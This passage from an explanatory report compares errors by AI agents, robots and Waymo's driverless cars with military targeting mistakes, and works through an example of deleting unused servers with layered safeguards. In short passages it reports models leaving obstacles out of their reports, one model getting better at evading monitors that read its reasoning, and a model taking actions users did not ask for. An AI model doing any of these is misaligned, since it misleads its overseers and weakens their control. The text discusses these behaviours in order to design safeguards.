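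*DERELAB* (2026) tested how models revise a conclusion when they learn of an exception, such as when a bird assumed to fly turns out to be a penguin. It found statistically significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. Qwen3-32B showed almost no bias when it reasoned at length before answering. One other model appeared unbiased, but only because of the order of the questions. Longer reasoning may therefore help an agent revise its conclusions, but the evidence is limited to one model and to logic puzzles.

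### Guessing instead of declining

Longer reasoning has not been as helpful in teaching models when to decline to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 collections of questions that a careful person would not answer outright. Some questions had no known answer, while others left out a necessary detail, rested on a false premise or relied on outdated information. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at abstaining, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which the training had covered.

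This may be because such training usually rewards a correct final answer, so a model gets no reward for declining but sometimes gets one for guessing. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved, but often don't indicate this in their answers. If that is right, part of the problem is getting the model to report uncertainty it already represents, which should be easier than training it to represent uncertainty in the first place.

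Newer figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall by an independent firm. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The denominator leaves out questions the model got right, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one, rather than the share of its answers that are wrong. In the firm's autumn 2026 results, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

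The firm's other scores imply a much higher rate for at least one leading model. It also publishes a net score, which appears to be the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If so, its results for two models are roughly as follows.

| Per 100 questions (rounded) | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | 5 | 22 |
| Partly right or not attempted | 37 | 10 |
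| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers nine more questions correctly and 17 more incorrectly. Those extra answers are worth having only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right one does good. This may hold for brainstorming, but not for identifying a building before an attack.

Models have improved quickly on this test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it, the best models scored slightly above zero. The top score is now 54, although the firm has since removed questions that had become too easy. The test is also harder on models than much agent work, because an agent can often look up what it doesn't know. But the agent must first recognise that it doesn't know, and a model that guesses freely may never search.

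Agents can also fail to report what went wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the models otherwise did about as well as their predecessor on most alignment tests. OpenAI found that extra instructions in its coding agent substantially reduced the omissions. A user who receives a report that mentions no problems with unfinished work will form a false belief about that work, as an army does about a target after a mistaken damage assessment.

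### Driverless cars in a construction closure

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways. Three of the cars had entered a section of US Route 101 near Burlingame that was closed for construction, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Another had tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department called the incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety".

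The order covered only California, but Waymo paused its freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where the company had offered them: San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rides on city streets continued.

Similar incidents on May 18 had led to an earlier restriction, and in June Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026). Waymo then changed the software, but the cars still drove into closures in the autumn. The news reports don't establish why. The cars may have failed to recognize the barriers, recognized them but misinterpreted which lanes were closed, or relied on an outdated map that showed the road open. More training images would fix only the first of these problems.

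Waymo's overall safety record is good. Its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, according to the company's own published analyses. Waymo also says that the construction incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

The record and the ban can both be justified, because an average over all driving is a poor measure of safety in rare conditions. Suppose closures account for one mile in 1,000 and a car is ten times as likely to crash there as elsewhere. Its overall crash rate would rise by less than 1%, too little to notice, even though road workers would face a serious danger. A target recogniser can likewise have an excellent average score and still fail in snow.

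### Robots that ask for help

A robot that is unsure what to do can sometimes ask a person. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit, Bodrova et al., 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for robots whose plans come from a language model. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The model lists several possible next actions as multiple-choice options, including "none of these", and gives each a probability. KnowNo then uses conformal prediction, with a threshold set on earlier examples, to decide which options remain plausible. The robot acts if only one option remains, and asks which bowl the person meant if both do.

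The robot's designers can choose how often it should succeed, and a stricter target makes it ask people more questions. Answering takes time, and someone who gets too many questions may stop reading them. In *Introspective Planning* (2024), Liang, Zhang and Fisac later cut down on unnecessary questions by having the model reason about what was ambiguous or unsafe before it chose. In *Explore until Confident* (2024), Ren and colleagues applied a similar idea to exploration. Their robot has to answer a question about a building, and it keeps exploring until it is confident enough to stop.

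KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the written description of the scene is correct. If the vision system has labelled the metal bowl "plastic", the model may rate only one action as sensible, and then the robot won't ask for help. The method therefore handles doubt about what the person wants much better than a confident error about what is on the counter.

Software agents now ask questions too. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra asks when the answer could change the outcome, continues work that doesn't depend on the reply, and waits for the user before consequential decisions. Whether it waits therefore depends on whether it judges a decision to be consequential.

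### Deleting an unused server

A civilian example shows what it would take to guard an agent against several of these errors at once. Suppose a company's inventory lists 1,000 rented servers as unused, and a manager tells an agent to delete them. The list is 90 days old, and 50 of the servers are actually in use. Of these, 35 have returned to daily work since the company compiled the list. The other 15 run one job each quarter, which the traffic monitor did not record because it covered only one month.

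In this example, which uses invented figures, an idle server costs $50 a month, and deleting a live one destroys data worth $20,000. If the agent deletes everything at once, it saves $47,500 a month but destroys data worth $1 million. The table shows how much three safeguards reduce the damage when the company applies them in order.

| Safeguard | Live servers still due for deletion | Cost of the safeguard |
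|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | None |
| A fresh observation just before deletion | 15 | Seconds per server |
| A search for signs of use | 3 | About 20 hours of staff time |
| A three-month hold on permanent deletion | 0, if the owners notice | About $5,400 |

Before any of these, the company can attach a date and a source to every entry. An agent has no reason to question an entry that reads "unused", but from "no network traffic in July, according to the monitor" it can tell that the entry is old and can't rule out a quarterly job. This requires a few extra fields and the discipline to fill them in. As with target records, the date has to be that of the last observation.

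Evidence that this helps agents is still preliminary. *PACMI* records where each memory came from, so that when one turns out to be false, the software can also withdraw the conclusions that depended on it. It keeps the old versions, which can help answer questions about the past. But its 100-case test supplies the correct links between memories, which a real agent would have to work out. Chao and colleagues built a prototype that revises related beliefs whenever a new one arrives. Neither approach ensures that the agent will act on the corrected belief, which *When Does Memory Help?* found to be a separate problem.

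By checking each server again just before deleting it, an agent can catch the 35 that have returned to daily work. If 0.04% of idle servers come back into use each day, about 3.5% of those on a 90-day-old list will be back in use. The chance that any one server comes back during the 1.7 seconds between the agent's check and its action is about one in 127 million. Most of the danger from ordinary change therefore comes from the list's age. But if the agent checked all the servers in the morning and deleted them that evening, it would have roughly a one-in-six chance of destroying at least one that had come back into use since the check.

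The seconds between an agent's check and its action matter more when an attacker can time a change to fall between them. Lilienthal and Hong combined the check and the action into a single tool, which cut the gap from 1.7 to 0.07 seconds. Rewriting users' requests to discourage risky plans only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. With all their defences together, the share of completed runs containing such a gap fell from 12% to 8%. Across 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight runs to five, which could easily be chance, so the shorter gap is the more convincing result.

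The 15 quarterly servers pass the fresh check because they are idle when the agent looks. To find them, the agent has to search for evidence against deletion: a scheduled job, a file on another machine that names the server, or an owner who still pays for it. Suppose this search finds 12 of the 15 and also flags 5% of the 950 servers that really are unused, because old files still mention them. Staff then have about 60 servers to review, which takes about 20 hours at 20 minutes each.

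An agent may need a specific instruction to search for contrary evidence, since *Failing to Falsify* treats the choice of evidence as a source of bias in its own right. Opening that evidence may not be enough, judging by the agents given a false hint in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. A second agent that has never seen the label "unused" could do the search instead, for the same reason that a fresh analyst might describe a drone video more accurately. None of these studies measured mistaken deletions, so the figure of 12 out of 15 is a guess.

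Three live servers remain, so the company needs a safeguard that the agent can't override. It can let the agent switch off a server and copy its disk, but not erase the copy. A separate program erases it after 92 days. Within that time, any quarterly job that needs the server should have failed and its owner complained, so staff can restore the server from the copy. Keeping copies of the remaining 905 servers at $2 a month each costs about $5,400 over three months, compared with a possible loss of $60,000. A 30-day hold would be cheaper but would include the run date of a given quarterly job only about one time in three.

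Whether an agent must stop should depend on the type of action, not on whether anyone detects a problem. Lilienthal and Hong built a monitor that halts an agent when it makes a risky sequence of calls. It caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those their agent planned. A rule that denies an agent permission to erase applies to every server, including those that look safe.

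There are also reasons to keep the stop outside the agent. In July 2026 OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user hadn't asked for, though it rarely did so. Mowshowitz relays OpenAI's finding that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Withholding permission is a stronger safeguard than telling the agent to wait, even if it usually follows that instruction. But someone will occasionally need to erase data quickly, for instance after a privacy breach, so a person has to be able to lift the stop.

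Finally, the company should record what happened to each server and where its label came from. The record should draw on system logs and owners' complaints, because the agent's report may leave out obstacles it met. If most of the restored servers were labelled using the one-month traffic monitor, the company can lengthen the monitoring period before the next clean-up. The record won't recover servers already erased, and somebody has to maintain it after the project ends.

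The Waymo case gives some support to keeping such a record. The record did not prevent new incursions, but it alerted California's regulator to them. The regulator could then see that the corrective steps taken after May had not worked, and it acted.

### Where the comparison with targeting fails

A company can restore a server from a copy, so it can often learn whether a deletion was safe by trying it. A strike has no equivalent of the three-month hold. The nearest option is to keep watching the building, which takes surveillance time and may let a real target escape.

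An agent can also check a server more easily than a targeting team can check a suspected headquarters. The agent can read the server's logs or write to its owner. The team usually can't contact the people inside the building, and if it could, fighters would have good reason to lie. Opponents also hide, use civilian buildings and imitate civilian behaviour, whereas people don't normally try to make a payroll server look idle. A search for contrary evidence is therefore less conclusive in war, though it would still have found the Minab school, which had its own website.

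The harms also differ in kind. A company that destroys its own data mostly harms itself and can decide how much risk to run. The people in a misidentified house have not accepted the risk, and the law does not let an attacker decide how much to impose on them by comparing dollar figures.

The agent studies also leave out much of what goes wrong in a military organisation. They test a single model, usually for minutes, in a situation the researchers designed to contain an error. In Minab and Kabul, warnings and corrections failed to pass between people in different agencies, under pressure from commanders. A model that scored perfectly on every benchmark above could still receive the wrong database entry. Commanders already use language models inside Maven, but none of these studies tested a model on targeting work, so their error rates can't be applied to targeting.

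Agents are easier to learn from than human teams in one respect, though. Researchers can run the same agent on the same problem hundreds of times and change only the order of the documents, or only the first hint, whereas they can't rerun the eight hours in Kabul with a strike team that hasn't heard about the white Corolla.
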